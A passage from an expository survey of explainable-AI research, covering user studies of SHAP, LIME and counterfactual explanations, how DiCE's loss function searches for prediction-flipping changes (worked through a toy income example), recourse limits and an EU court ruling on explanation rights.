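Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, compared three of the standard charts for SHAP values in two experiments with 546 people. In a bar chart, every bar starts at zero. In a waterfall plot, the bars are laid end to end, from the average prediction to the one being explained. In a force plot, they are packed into a single line, with positive and negative contributions on opposite sides of the prediction.

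Participants answered questions about predicted house prices in Boston. They did about equally well with the bar chart and the waterfall plot, although several questions concerned the combined effect of features, which the waterfall plot is designed to show. They did worse with the force plot in the first experiment, mainly when they had not yet seen another chart. Redesigning the waterfall and force plots did not clearly improve the results. Participants who reported knowing more about AI scored slightly lower.

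Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend plain bar charts. The force plot was the only horizontal chart of the three, so its poor results may come from its layout rather than its basic idea. The model predicted prices rather than classes, so none of the questions tested whether readers could tell how close a case was to a threshold.

Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) looked at close cases in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*. Their 46 participants all had experience in machine learning or data science; 24 saw LIME charts and 22 saw SHAP charts. The model sorted Boston apartments into three price classes. After studying three apartments with explanations, participants answered questions about how the features affected the predictions for two new ones. They gained two points for each correct answer and lost one for each wrong answer.

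The SHAP group averaged 8.18 points on the apartment far from the decision boundary (where the predicted class changes) and 5.55 on the one close to it. The LIME group scored 5.42 and 6.0, which is not a significant change. The SHAP group therefore lost its advantage near the boundary and scored slightly below the LIME group. The study used only one apartment at each distance, and everyone saw them in the same order, so something else about the second apartment could have caused the drop.

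The participants' comments revealed more specific problems. SHAP's charts change scale from one case to the next, so a long bar can represent a tiny contribution, and some readers mistook such bars for strong influences. LIME's bins puzzled readers because two apartments in the same price class could have different ranges for the same feature, without explanation. Someone who compares Ana's explanation with a neighbour's may well run into both problems.

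Jalali and colleagues then added explained examples near the boundary, including some that the model had misclassified. The number of people who correctly identified both the true class and the model's wrong prediction rose from 4 to 15 with LIME and from 7 to 12 with SHAP. But the test used the same apartments as before, so practice may explain part of the gain.

### Predicting the effect of a change

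Readers often want to know what would happen if a feature's value were higher. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tested this with SimEvals, a method they introduced in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. Before recruiting participants, researchers train a small neural network on the information the participants will receive. If the network can't learn to answer the questions, the explanation probably doesn't contain the answers.

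The task concerned furniture described by two features, height and length. Participants saw an item, its predicted price and an explanation, and had to say whether greater length would raise the price. The relationship between size and price was curved and differed from item to item, so participants couldn't memorise it. Each group had 20 online workers, who practised on 15 items and then answered 15 more without feedback.

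| Explanation | People | Neural network, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 69% | 99.7% |
| SHAP | 41% | 65% |
| None | 49% | 60% |

Only LIME helped. The network's results suggest that the SHAP charts held little information about the answer, and that their readers were not simply careless. Because SHAP compares the item with the average, a longer-than-average table can have a positive SHAP value for length even if making it longer would lower the price. The SHAP group scored 41%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing but not significantly different from the score of the group without an explanation.

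LIME's 69% has a wide margin of about 12 percentage points either way, because some people learned to use the coefficients and others did not. The result also depends on the coefficients behaving like slopes. Binning can stop them from doing so, as it did for Ana's hours, so the advantage may not carry over to the charts the library normally produces.

In a second task, Chen and colleagues replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age in some versions of the Adult data, and asked people whether a model had this fault. Participants could look at plots of 1,000 explanations together. They were right 67% of the time with SHAP and 48% with LIME, the reverse of the order in the first task. A method that helps people spot a fault in the data may therefore be useless for telling one person what to change.

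The task came from a 2020 study in which Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed data scientists using such charts. Chen and colleagues report that only 4 of the 11 data scientists mentioned the corrupted ages, and 3 noticed that some features duplicated others. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) adds that people in Kaur and colleagues' research were less likely to understand SHAP charts than simpler explanations, and found them more demanding. Technical training evidently doesn't remove the difficulty, although noticing a fault unprompted is harder than answering a yes-or-no question.

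### How much accuracy in the explanation matters

Researchers often present a new variant of LIME as better because it imitates the model more closely. Baer and colleagues tested whether such improvements help readers. Their experiment showed 200 people highlighted curves from time series rather than tabular data. The highlight overlapped the decisive part of the curve by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group.

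Participants predicted the simulated AI's decisions with average accuracies of 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5%, compared with 50% from guessing. The 6.6-percentage-point difference between the two best groups is inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The drop in accuracy from 85% to 70% overlap was significant. Below 70% overlap, further errors made little difference, and the data rule out an additional loss of 10 points or more.

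With fully correct highlights, some people predicted nearly every case correctly while others stayed close to chance, a split that the averages don't show. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 75% right. Worse explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to use them.

This suggests that slightly improving a poor explanation may not help its readers. When the explanation is already good, the data are consistent with a small improvement having either no benefit or a substantial one. The percentages can't be applied directly to tables, because every error here was a highlight shifted sideways. A feature ranking can instead have two features in the wrong order or a wrong sign, which a reader who knows the subject may notice.

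### Feeling that one understands

People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Feature rankings seem likely to encourage it, because a short list of familiar words looks like a complete account.

Jalali and colleagues asked 20 of their participants which of the two apartments had been harder. Fifteen chose the first, and some said they had since learned how to use the charts. None of the 15 had answered the questions about the second apartment correctly. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with their accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) when the highlights were fully correct. In the other groups, most of the correlations were close to zero. Confidence was therefore least informative when the explanation was wrong, and a reader cannot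 tell when an explanation is wrong.

The evidence is mixed. Collaris and colleagues found that people who considered a chart more informative also answered more questions correctly. Basic instruction may also help. When Dieber and Kirrane showed a LIME chart to six people who were new to such explanations, only one could say why the model had made its prediction. After an explanation of the chart's parts, four described a second chart correctly, and their average rating of how well they could interpret it rose from 3.66 to 7.66 out of 10. Because the study had only six participants, it gives a reason to try adding instructions but little more.

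### Three documented misreadings

People can mistake a local ranking for a global one. Ana's hours have a weight of 0, but they would decide the outcome if she had a degree. From the ranking alone, she might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores working hours. In the preliminary results of *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), people given Shapley explanations overestimated how far they could generalise from them.

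People often take a feature's weight to show how changing that feature would change the prediction. Collaris and colleagues asked participants what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. The correct answer was that this can't be determined from SHAP values alone, but 91% predicted either a rise or a fall. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* likewise found that feature rankings made people wrongly think they knew enough to obtain a different outcome.

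The mistake could hurt Ana. An investment gain alone would take her well past the threshold, but her lack of one ranks last among her three non-zero SHAP values, so it looks like the least useful thing to change. A degree would add 2 points, which is just enough, though her chart seems to show that it would add only 0.6.

People can mistake a feature's importance to the classifier for a real-world cause. The classifier adds 2 points to Ana's score for being married, but that doesn't show that marriage raises anyone's pay. *EUCA* (2021), a design framework for explanations aimed at lay users, calls this mistake a causal illusion and suggests warning people that changing an important feature may not change the outcome in the real world.

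Familiar feature names probably make the illusion stronger. Collaris and colleagues suspect that many of their participants answered from common sense, reasoning that more crime must lower house prices whatever the model does. Jalali and colleagues noticed the same habit in a trial run and replaced the names with codes from F1 to F5. That worked for the experiment, but an explanation for someone like Ana has to use the real names.

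## How DiCE finds changes that flip a prediction

A counterfactual is an altered version of the instance that receives a different prediction. It shows what would have to change to flip the prediction, which a feature ranking does not. Anyone who can query the model can check a counterfactual by feeding in the altered row, but there is no such simple test for LIME's surrogate. Most instances have a great many counterfactuals, and only a few would be useful to the person concerned, so the difficulty is choosing among them.

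### The nearest row with another outcome

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions without describing the model's internal logic. In their example, a lender turns down an applicant earning £30,000 who would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. They hoped counterfactuals would help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time.

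Their method looks for the smallest change that produces the wanted output. For an instance *x*, it finds the row *x*′ that solves

argmin over *x*′, max over λ, of λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *f*(*x*′) is the model's output for the altered row, *y*′ is the target output and *d* is the distance between the two rows. The factor λ sets the penalty for missing the target. In practice, the program solves for *x*′, raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to *y*′.

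The distance adds up the changes to the separate features:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*xₖ* − *x*′*ₖ*| / MAD*ₖ*

MAD*ₖ* is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, which is the median gap between the feature's values and their median. Dividing by it puts hours and dollars on a comparable scale. Adding absolute differences rather than squared ones favours solutions that change only a few features, which are easier to describe.

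The choice of distance strongly affects which changes the search proposes. Wachter and colleagues trained a neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distances, and with race restricted to its two valid values, the search proposed an earlier grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another, on a scale that normally ends at 4. For the same network and students, the search with the MAD-weighted distance kept the earlier grades the same and changed the exam score and, for the black students, also their race.

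### The three terms of DiCE's loss

One nearest row may be useless to the person who receives it, for instance if it changes something she can't change. Wachter and colleagues suggested collecting several by starting the search from different random points. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, made variety part of the objective instead. Their method, DiCE, searches for *k* counterfactuals *c*₁ to *cₖ* together and minimises

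loss = (1/*k*) × Σ yloss(*f*(*cᵢ*), *y*) + (λ₁/*k*) × Σ dist(*cᵢ*, *x*) − λ₂ × det(**K**)

The first term is about *validity*, meaning that each row must actually receive the other prediction. Squared error would be a poor penalty here. It would keep pushing a predicted probability of 70% towards 100%, although anything over 50% already flips the class, and the extra push requires larger changes to the row. DiCE uses a hinge loss:

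yloss = max(0, 1 − *z* × logit(*f*(*c*)))

The logit is the model's raw output before it is converted to a probability, and it is 0 at a probability of 50%. The sign *z* is 1 or −1, depending on which class the person wants. The penalty falls to zero once the probability of that class reaches about 73%, so it favors changes that take the prediction slightly past the 50% threshold but does not reward going further.

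The second term is *proximity*, the average distance from the original instance. For numeric features, DiCE uses the average MAD-scaled difference. For categorical features, it uses the share that differ, so moving from high school to a doctorate counts the same as moving from one type of employer to another. Mothilal and colleagues considered but rejected distances based on how common each category is, because frequency is a poor guide to how hard a change would be.

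The third term is *diversity*. **K** is a grid of similarities between the counterfactuals, and its entry for *cᵢ* and *cⱼ* is 1 / (1 + dist(*cᵢ*, *cⱼ*)). The determinant of the grid is 0 if two of the counterfactuals are identical, and it grows as they move apart. For two counterfactuals it reduces to

det(**K**) = 1 − (1 / (1 + dist(*c*₁, *c*₂)))²

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. Mothilal and colleagues tried various values and settled on 0.5 for proximity and 1 for diversity.

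### Ana's counterfactuals

Ana's score is 2 and she needs 4. If all four of her features count as categorical, each change adds a quarter to her distance from the original row:

| Altered version of Ana | Distance | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a degree | 0.25 | 4 | above $50,000 |
| With an investment gain | 0.25 | 6 | above $50,000 |
| With 60 hours | 0.25 | 2 | at most $50,000 |
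| With a degree and 60 hours | 0.50 | 5 | above $50,000 |
| With a degree and 20 hours | 0.50 | 3 | at most $50,000 |
| With an investment gain, unmarried | 0.50 | 4 | above $50,000 |

A degree or an investment gain would flip Ana's prediction on its own, but longer hours would not. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) calls a fact a "but-for" cause of a prediction if changing it alone would have produced the other outcome. Ana's lack of a degree and her lack of a gain are both but-for causes. Anchors looks for conditions that are enough to keep her below the line, and neither of these facts is enough by itself.

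Suppose DiCE has to return two counterfactuals. The "degree" row and the "gain" row differ on two of four features, so their distance is 0.5 and their diversity is 1 − (1/1.5)² = 0.56. The "degree" row and the "degree with 60 hours" row differ only on hours, so their distance is 0.25 and their diversity is 1 − (1/1.25)² = 0.36. DiCE would choose the first pair because it is both more diverse and closer to Ana.

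The preference is sensible, since the second pair is really one suggestion with an optional extra. But the loss has a less welcome consequence, which shows up when a third pair enters the comparison. (The calculation gives every flipped row a validity penalty of zero. The real hinge loss would still penalise rows that land exactly on the threshold.)

| Pair of counterfactuals | 0.5 × average distance | Diversity | Loss |
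|---|---|---|---|
| Degree; investment gain | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.43 |
| Degree; degree with 60 hours | 0.19 | 0.36 | −0.17 |
| Degree with 60 hours; investment gain and unmarried | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.50 |

The third pair has the lowest loss of any pair. Yet to follow it, Ana would have to either work 20 extra hours that she doesn't need for the flip or end her marriage, which lowers her score. Both changes appear only because they make the two rows differ on every feature. With λ₁ at 1 instead of 0.5, the simple pair would have the lowest loss. The published weights came from experiments on real tables with more features, so they may not suit a table with four. Still, a user who sees a strange extra change in a counterfactual should suspect the diversity term before concluding that the model requires the change.

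### Running the search

DiCE's original version starts from random rows and improves them by gradient descent for up to 5,000 steps. At each step, it calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each feature would reduce the loss, then changes the feature in that direction. Categories have no in-between values, so DiCE temporarily represents each one as a number between 0 and 1. An extra penalty makes the numbers for a feature add up to 1, and at the end DiCE picks the category with the largest number.

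A later step removes some of the needless changes by restoring numeric features that differ only slightly from the original, one at a time, as long as the prediction stays flipped. In the 2020 version, this step doesn't restore categorical features, so it would not fix Ana's third pair.

Users can also restrict the search beforehand. They can list the features that may vary, set a permitted range for each (for example, income may not rise above $200,000) or give a higher weight to features that are hard to change. DiCE applies none of these restrictions automatically. The library's source code, which InterpretML hosts with its documentation, lets all features vary by default.

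Gradient descent needs a model whose output responds smoothly to small changes. The output of a decision tree stays flat and then jumps, so there is no slope to follow. InterpretML's *Quick introduction to generating counterfactual explanations using DiCE* lists three search modes that only require the model's predictions:

- Randomised search samples rows near the instance and looks for ones with the wanted prediction.
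- Genetic search keeps the best candidates from each round and varies them to produce the next.
- K-D tree search uses an index of the training data to look up the nearest existing rows in the wanted class.

For Ana, a program can try all 24 rows, so DiCE's search is unnecessary. The Adult dataset has 14 features and far too many combinations to list, and a search may miss the nearest counterfactual. The output doesn't show when this happens, because a row that flips the prediction is valid even if a closer one exists.

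### Results on Adult and two later variants

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE in 2020 on four datasets, including a version of Adult with eight features. For 500 people from each test set, they requested up to ten counterfactuals per person to explain a small neural network's predictions. Nearly 100% of the rows DiCE returned were distinct and valid. The methods without a diversity term did worse as the number requested grew, partly because they returned duplicates. On Adult, their counterfactuals hardly differed from one another in the categorical features. DiCE's counterfactuals were more varied, but they made somewhat larger changes to the original row.

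The DiCE paper also tries to estimate how much a set of counterfactuals reveals about the model's behaviour near the original instance. In place of a human reader, it uses a simple program that is given only the original instance and its counterfactuals, and assigns each new row the class of the most similar one. With four counterfactuals on the Adult dataset, the program identified nearby rows in the "above $50,000" class with an F1 score of 0.44. (F1 combines the share of such rows found with the share of positive answers that are right, and 1 is perfect.) LIME's surrogate scored 0.19, despite its 5,000 samples. The comparison is encouraging, but neither score is high, and a person may generalise from examples quite differently from the program.

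*DiCE-Extended* (Bakir, Goktas and Akyuz, 2025) adds a fourth term to the loss for robustness to small disturbances, measured by the overlap between the counterfactuals and slightly altered copies of them. On the Adult dataset, 77% to 89% of counterfactuals were valid with ordinary DiCE, depending on the type of model, compared with 89% to 99% with DiCE-Extended. Across four datasets and three types of model, the share of valid counterfactuals rose in ten of twelve combinations. It fell in the other two, both on German credit data, once from 70% to 45%. The new term may not have produced the gains, because changing its weight moved the measured robustness by only about 0.0003. The validity figures for ordinary DiCE are also well below those from 2020, so users can't count on near-perfect validity with a different model or version of the software.

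Bensalem, Djelil and colleagues (2026), in *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge*, address changes that are too small to mean anything to the reader. If someone considers any week between 35 and 45 hours "full-time", a counterfactual that moves her from 40 to 42 hours is still full-time to her. Their variant, DiCE_f, takes such a vocabulary from the person who will read the explanation and measures distance in those terms, with gradual boundaries between them.

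With a model that predicted late arrivals of American flights, only 30.8% of ordinary DiCE's counterfactuals consisted entirely of noticeable changes, meaning changes that would alter the reader's description. Almost all the others mixed noticeable and unnoticeable changes, so a reader could easily miss part of what the flip required. DiCE_f reached 100%, as its design guarantees, but it didn't make the explanations shorter. With the model trained on the original data, both methods changed a median of five features. The experiment involved no readers, and Bensalem and colleagues treated every change of category as noticeable, so it is unclear how much DiCE_f would add on Adult, where most features are categorical.

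### From a flipped input to recourse

*Recourse* is advice that a person can act on to get a different decision. A counterfactual by itself shows only that the model gives a different prediction for another row. To count as recourse, the row must have values the person could reach, account for whatever else would change while she makes those changes, and still get the different prediction when she applies again.

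In one example, Mothilal and colleagues explain the prediction for a single woman of 22 who finished high school and works 45 hours a week in a service job. In one of the four counterfactuals DiCE returns, she is a married man of 65 with a master's degree. In another, she is 47, married and in a white-collar job, working 33 hours a week. These counterfactuals may be correct about the model, but she can do little with them.

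Freezing sex, race and age is right for advice but would be a mistake in an audit, where the auditor needs to see changes of race. In Wachter and colleagues' law school counterfactuals, two black students would have received an average prediction if they had scored better on the exam and been white. With the distances used there, a counterfactual that changes race shows that the model's treatment of that person depends on race.

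A model may use race even if no counterfactual changes it. Ana's two nearest counterfactuals don't change her marital status, but being married gives her two of the four points she needs. If she were unmarried and had a degree, she would score 2 and stay below the threshold. Marriage is missing from her counterfactuals only because it already counts in her favour, so someone who read them as a list of what the classifier considers would overlook it.

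### Changes with consequences

Freezing age creates another problem, because people get older while they follow the advice. DiCE changes features as if they were independent. On the Adult dataset, nearly 80% of its counterfactuals changed the person's education, and more than a third of these were impossible, mostly because they raised the level of education without raising the person's age. Among people who already had an advanced degree, almost half of the education changes were impossible, since many replaced the degree with a lower one.

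Mothilal and colleagues remove such rows afterwards with rules such as "if education rises, age must rise". This only removes problems that someone has written a rule for, and one in Ana's case is easy to miss. If she cuts her working week to 20 hours to study and is still working 20 hours when she graduates, her score will be 3 and the prediction won't change. The counterfactual "with a degree" is correct, but it assumes that she keeps working 40 hours. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues likewise treat features as independent, and they acknowledge that recourse must account for the links between them.

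Smith (2023), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanations Using Pearl's Counterfactual Method*, generated data about imaginary students from formulas, so the true causes of each outcome were known. He obtained 30 counterfactuals from DiCE and used the formulas to work out by hand what each change would do to the student's real outcome. In ten cases, the outcome would have stayed in the same class. Five of those ten came from a set-up in which DiCE had altered a feature that had no effect on the outcome, although the classifier had learned to use it for prediction.

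The rate of one in three is weak evidence, because the sample is tiny and at least one of the conflicts came down to 0.01 points. But the difference between changing a prediction and changing the outcome being predicted is important. Ana's classifier adds 4 points for any investment gain, so selling one share at a small profit might move her above the line without changing her pay. An organisation that noticed people doing this would have good reason to change the model.

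Wachter and colleagues defend counterfactuals that ignore causes. An accurate causal model is hard to build and harder to explain to a lay audience, and some uses, such as checking a file for mistakes, don't need one. If the record wrongly states that Ana has no degree, the counterfactual "with a degree" shows her that the mistake decided the outcome. She can correct it without years of study and without affecting her hours. The defence is convincing for contesting a decision, but much weaker for planning what to do next.

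### Rows unlike any in the data

A search for the smallest change that flips a prediction may end in a region with no training examples, where the model's output is arbitrary. Wachter and colleagues note that their method closely resembles the one researchers use to fool image classifiers, where a change too small for people to notice produces a completely different label. They conclude that a counterfactual has to be possible as well as close.

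Limiting each feature to the range in the training data rules out a grade average of 8.4, but it doesn't rule out impossible combinations such as a husband who has never married. K-D tree search is stricter. According to InterpretML's *dice_ml.explainer_interfaces package*, it returns the nearest data points of the wanted class, so each suggestion comes from an actual row in the table. That row may differ from the instance on several features unrelated to the flip, and showing somebody's record could raise privacy concerns. Ana may also be unable to acquire a combination of features that somebody else has.

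### Advice that expires

Mothilal and colleagues assume that the model stays the same. But organisations retrain their models, and a degree takes long enough for this to happen several times. Suppose that while Ana studies, a new version of the classifier raises the threshold from 4 to 5. Her degree still brings her score to 4, which is no longer enough. An investment gain, or a degree combined with 60 hours, would still be enough.

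A search for the smallest change tends to produce counterfactuals that only just cross the threshold, and these are the easiest for a model update to overturn. The margin in DiCE's hinge loss gives some protection but requires larger changes. DiCE-Extended adds a term for robustness to small disturbances to the counterfactuals, but Bakir and colleagues still list validity after model updates as an open challenge. The only complete solution may be for the organisation to promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, however the model changes.

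### Choosing among equally near answers

"With a degree" and "with an investment gain" are equally far from Ana under DiCE's distance for categories. A distance based on how common each value is would put the degree closer, because 30% of people have a degree and only 10% have an investment gain. Ana's own ranking would depend on whether she has savings to invest or time to study, which the table doesn't include.

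Showing both answers is better than picking one arbitrarily, which is the main argument for DiCE's diversity term. However, the number of possible counterfactuals grows quickly with the number of features, and Mothilal and colleagues raise the possibility that too many options would overwhelm people. Somebody still has to choose a few to show, so whoever sets the distance and the weights has some control over what a person learns about a decision. A lender could favour the counterfactuals that suit its business, even if all the ones it shows are true. Letting the person set the constraints would reduce this risk if she understands what they do.

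### Case C-203/22

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The EU's highest court has since ruled that people are entitled to one. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

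*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its judgment of 27 February 2025, states that the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Merely handing over the algorithm is not enough. To meet the requirement, it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

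The Court suggests providing the kind of information a counterfactual contains but, by using the word "could", does not require it. Telling Ana that a degree would have changed her result would fit the suggestion, but it probably wouldn't meet the whole obligation, because it leaves out that the classifier also used her marriage. The stated purpose is to let people understand and challenge a decision, and the press release does not require organisations to offer changes that a person could realistically make.

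## What people conclude from a counterfactual

If Ana reads that the classifier would have put her above $50,000 if she had a degree, she might learn how to change her own result, including that she has to keep working at least 40 hours. She might also get better at predicting the classifier's output for other people, such as an unmarried colleague with a degree. Or she might just feel satisfied with the explanation. Studies often treat all three as "understanding", though a person can have any one without the others.

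The strongest evidence for counterfactuals is that they help people work out how to change the prediction being explained, particularly when they give a range of values instead of a single one. The evidence is mixed on whether they help people predict the model's output for other cases. People tend to rate counterfactuals above plain causal statements, but do not always learn more from them.

Few researchers who propose a counterfactual method test it with users. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations. Only 21% of the papers included user testing, and about 7% tested a specific property of the method.

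### Predicting other cases

Warren and colleagues' experiment used a fictional phone app that determines whether someone has drunk too much to drive legally. Its answer depends on units of alcohol, body weight, length of the drinking session, gender, and whether the person's stomach is full. The 127 volunteers first guessed the app's answer for a series of people and saw the correct answer after each guess. One group also read counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 5, and another read causal ones, such as that he was over the limit because he drank 5 units. A control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then predicted the app's answers for new people, without explanations or feedback.

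The counterfactual group predicted more accurately than the control group, so its members had learned something that applied to new cases. But they did no better than the group given causal statements. Both kinds of explanation identify the feature that decided the case, and people may have relied mostly on that information.

Participants understood explanations about categories (gender, full or empty stomach) more easily than explanations about numbers (units, weight, duration). Warren and colleagues had expected this, because when people imagine how an accident could have been avoided, they rarely think of changing a continuous quantity such as speed. Another reason may be that a yes-or-no feature has only one alternative, so a counterfactual about Ana's degree covers every value the degree can take. If Mary learns from a counterfactual that she would have been under the limit at 80 kg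 instead of 75, she still doesn't know whether 77 kg would have been enough.

Most methods for generating counterfactuals don't account for this difference. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may follow advice to move a credit score "from bad to good" more easily than advice to raise it from 3.4 to 4.6. DiCE_f would suit this finding because it uses the reader's own vocabulary to measure changes.

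Celar and Byrne (2023) ran four further experiments in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*. In the first, 177 people rated the explanations for 16 decisions and then predicted the decisions in 16 new cases. Some worked with a drink-driving app and others with an app that judged the safety of chemicals from features such as pH and exposure duration. Participants rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal statements, but again predicted the app's decisions no more accurately with them. In the second experiment, people made their own decisions about the cases instead of predicting the app's, and counterfactuals improved their accuracy more than causal statements. No group went without explanations, so the experiments can't show how much either kind helped overall.

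When the app was right, people were more accurate about drink-driving, which they knew something about, than about chemicals. In the last two experiments, where the app's decisions and explanations were wrong, they were more accurate about chemicals. Prior knowledge seems to help people follow a sensible model but hinder them when the model behaves strangely. Income is a familiar subject, so studies on Adult may overstate how well readers would follow a model that behaves oddly. Readers might misjudge even Ana's classifier, since most people would expect longer hours to raise a predicted income whether or not the person has a degree.

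What people learn also depends on which counterfactual they see. Researchers often prefer *plausible* counterfactuals, which resemble actual rows in the data, to the closest ones, which may not. Kuhl and colleagues compared the two in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), using an abstract game in which everyday knowledge was no help. Players learned faster from the closest counterfactuals, probably because these lie just across the threshold and so show roughly where it is. A plausible counterfactual may lie well beyond the threshold and differ from the original in ways unrelated to the change in prediction. The result supports using the closest counterfactual to teach somebody how a model works. It gives less support for using it as advice, because Ana, unlike a player in the game, can't try any combination she likes.

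### One point or a range

The usual counterfactual is a single point, an altered row with one value for each feature. A *region* instead gives a range for each feature. When the method guarantees the region, every row inside it receives the other prediction. For Ana, one such region is "married, with a degree, working 40 or 60 hours, with or without an investment gain", and every row in it scores at least 4.

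Unlike the point "with a degree", the region shows that she must keep working at least 40 hours, that she can work more, and that she can ignore investment gains if she gets the degree. Its conditions also include her marriage, although neither of her two nearest counterfactuals changes it.

VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, tested the two formats with 252 people, who played the role of rejected loan applicants. A random forest had decided each application using the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and its term. Participants could see an explanation while they answered twelve questions. Four asked which of three changes was most likely to get the application approved, and four asked whether an altered application would succeed. The other four described an accepted application and asked which feature, if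 it changed slightly, was most likely to cause a rejection.

| | Single point | Region |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (out of 12) | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 25) | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Confident answers (out of 4) | 1.31 | 2.17 |

The difference is very large for this kind of study, and it held for all three types of question. Someone guessing throughout would probably get between four and five right, so people with single points did only a little better than chance.

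Participants' descriptions of how they answered suggest why. Of the 125 people shown single points, 45 judged an application by how close it was to the suggested values. That is unreliable, because an application close to those values can fall on the wrong side of the threshold while a more distant one is approved. Of the 127 people shown regions, only 14 relied on closeness. Fifty-nine checked whether the values fell within the ranges, and 42 looked for the feature with the least room to move.

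The test somewhat favoured regions because a region, unlike a point, often contains the answer to these questions. This is also a practical advantage, since applicants need that information. But the explanation stayed on the screen, so the scores measure how well people can read a region, not what they would remember about the model.

People can also mistake a region for a complete list of the rows that get the wanted prediction. A row outside the region may get it too. For example, Ana would score 7 at 20 hours if she had a degree and an investment gain, even though 20 hours is outside her range.

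How the explanation looked mattered much less. VanNostrand and colleagues showed each format as a table, sentences or number lines and found no clear effect on understanding, though people given number lines finished in 6.0 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for people given sentences.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, found a smaller benefit in a harder task. They gave 236 people ten facts about each of a series of Dutch houses. Each person was in one of four groups, which received no explanation, SHAP values, single counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The counterfactuals described changes that would lower the predicted price by €50,000.

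For the first 20 houses, participants saw the AI's predicted price and the explanation, and estimated the true price. Only the interval group's estimates were significantly closer to the true price than those of the group without explanations. For the next 20, participants estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction from the facts alone. No group differed significantly from the others on either estimate, so there is no sign that people had learned to predict the model's output.

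The three explanation groups did not differ significantly from one another, so Röber and colleagues go further than their results when they conclude that intervals are clearly superior to the other explanations. The single-point group narrowly missed significance against the control group (p = 0.079). Closeness to the true price is also a doubtful measure of understanding, because people could get closer just by staying near the AI's estimate, which was on the screen. The interval group did prove more willing to rely on the AI, letting it set the price instead of setting it themselves significantly more often than the control group did in a final round of 30 houses. The difference disappeared for the houses with three of the ten facts hidden.

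Together, the two experiments support using ranges to tell people what they would have to change. Neither shows that seeing ranges helps people learn to predict the model's output once the explanation is no longer shown.

### One example or several

DiCE can also give people more information by showing several counterfactuals at once. Bove (2023), in *Designing and evaluating explanation user interfaces for complex Machine Learning systems*, tested this in a Paris laboratory with 109 people who knew little about AI or finance. They all read about Swann, a 26-year-old freelance designer whose loan application a model had judged too risky. One group saw a single counterfactual from DiCE, another saw 23, and a third saw the same 23 with tools for filtering them and ratings of how feasible each change was.

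On seven questions that all the groups could answer, participants averaged 4.16 correct answers with one example, 5.14 with 23, and 5.0 with 23 and the tools. Both improvements over the single example were significant. Most of the questions were about what the displayed suggestions meant for Swann, so the scores again measure how well people read a result, not how well they predict other cases.

Seeing several examples may also make people less likely to add reasons of their own. When asked to explain the rejection in their own words, 21 of the 35 people who saw one example added reasons they had come up with themselves, such as the lack of a stable job. Fifteen of those who saw 23 examples did so, as did 11 of those who had the tools.

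But the larger sets led to a new mistake. Fifteen people, about equally divided between the two groups with 23 examples, thought they could combine changes from separate counterfactuals. One proposed a smaller loan, a new job and a ten-year wait, each taken from a different example. Each counterfactual is a complete alternative, so combining them adds needless work and may not even change the prediction. The pair that DiCE's loss favoured for Ana was a degree with 60 hours, or an investment gain while unmarried. If she took the degree and the longer hours from the first and the divorce from the second, she would score 3 and stay below the threshold. Putting the word "or" between the examples might prevent this mistake, but Bove did not test this.

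The filtering tools and feasibility ratings did not improve understanding. On the full set of 14 questions, people with them averaged 9.66 and people without them 9.78. The tools did seem to help people choose, since ten picked out the most feasible examples with them and only four did without them. Twenty-three counterfactuals are far more than most applicants would want to read, and Bove suggests repeating the experiment with fewer. Some of DiCE's suggestions were strange, including a huge change to the loan amount, which Bove attributes to a poor match between DiCE and the random forest. We can't tell from the study how many good examples would be best.

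### DiCE's suggestions in a game

A more direct test of DiCE lets people act on its suggestions and see the results. Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, built a game in which players feed an alien creature leaves from five plants, only three of which affect its health. A player who chose a poor diet could press a help button to get a counterfactual, a similar diet that the model would classify as healthy.

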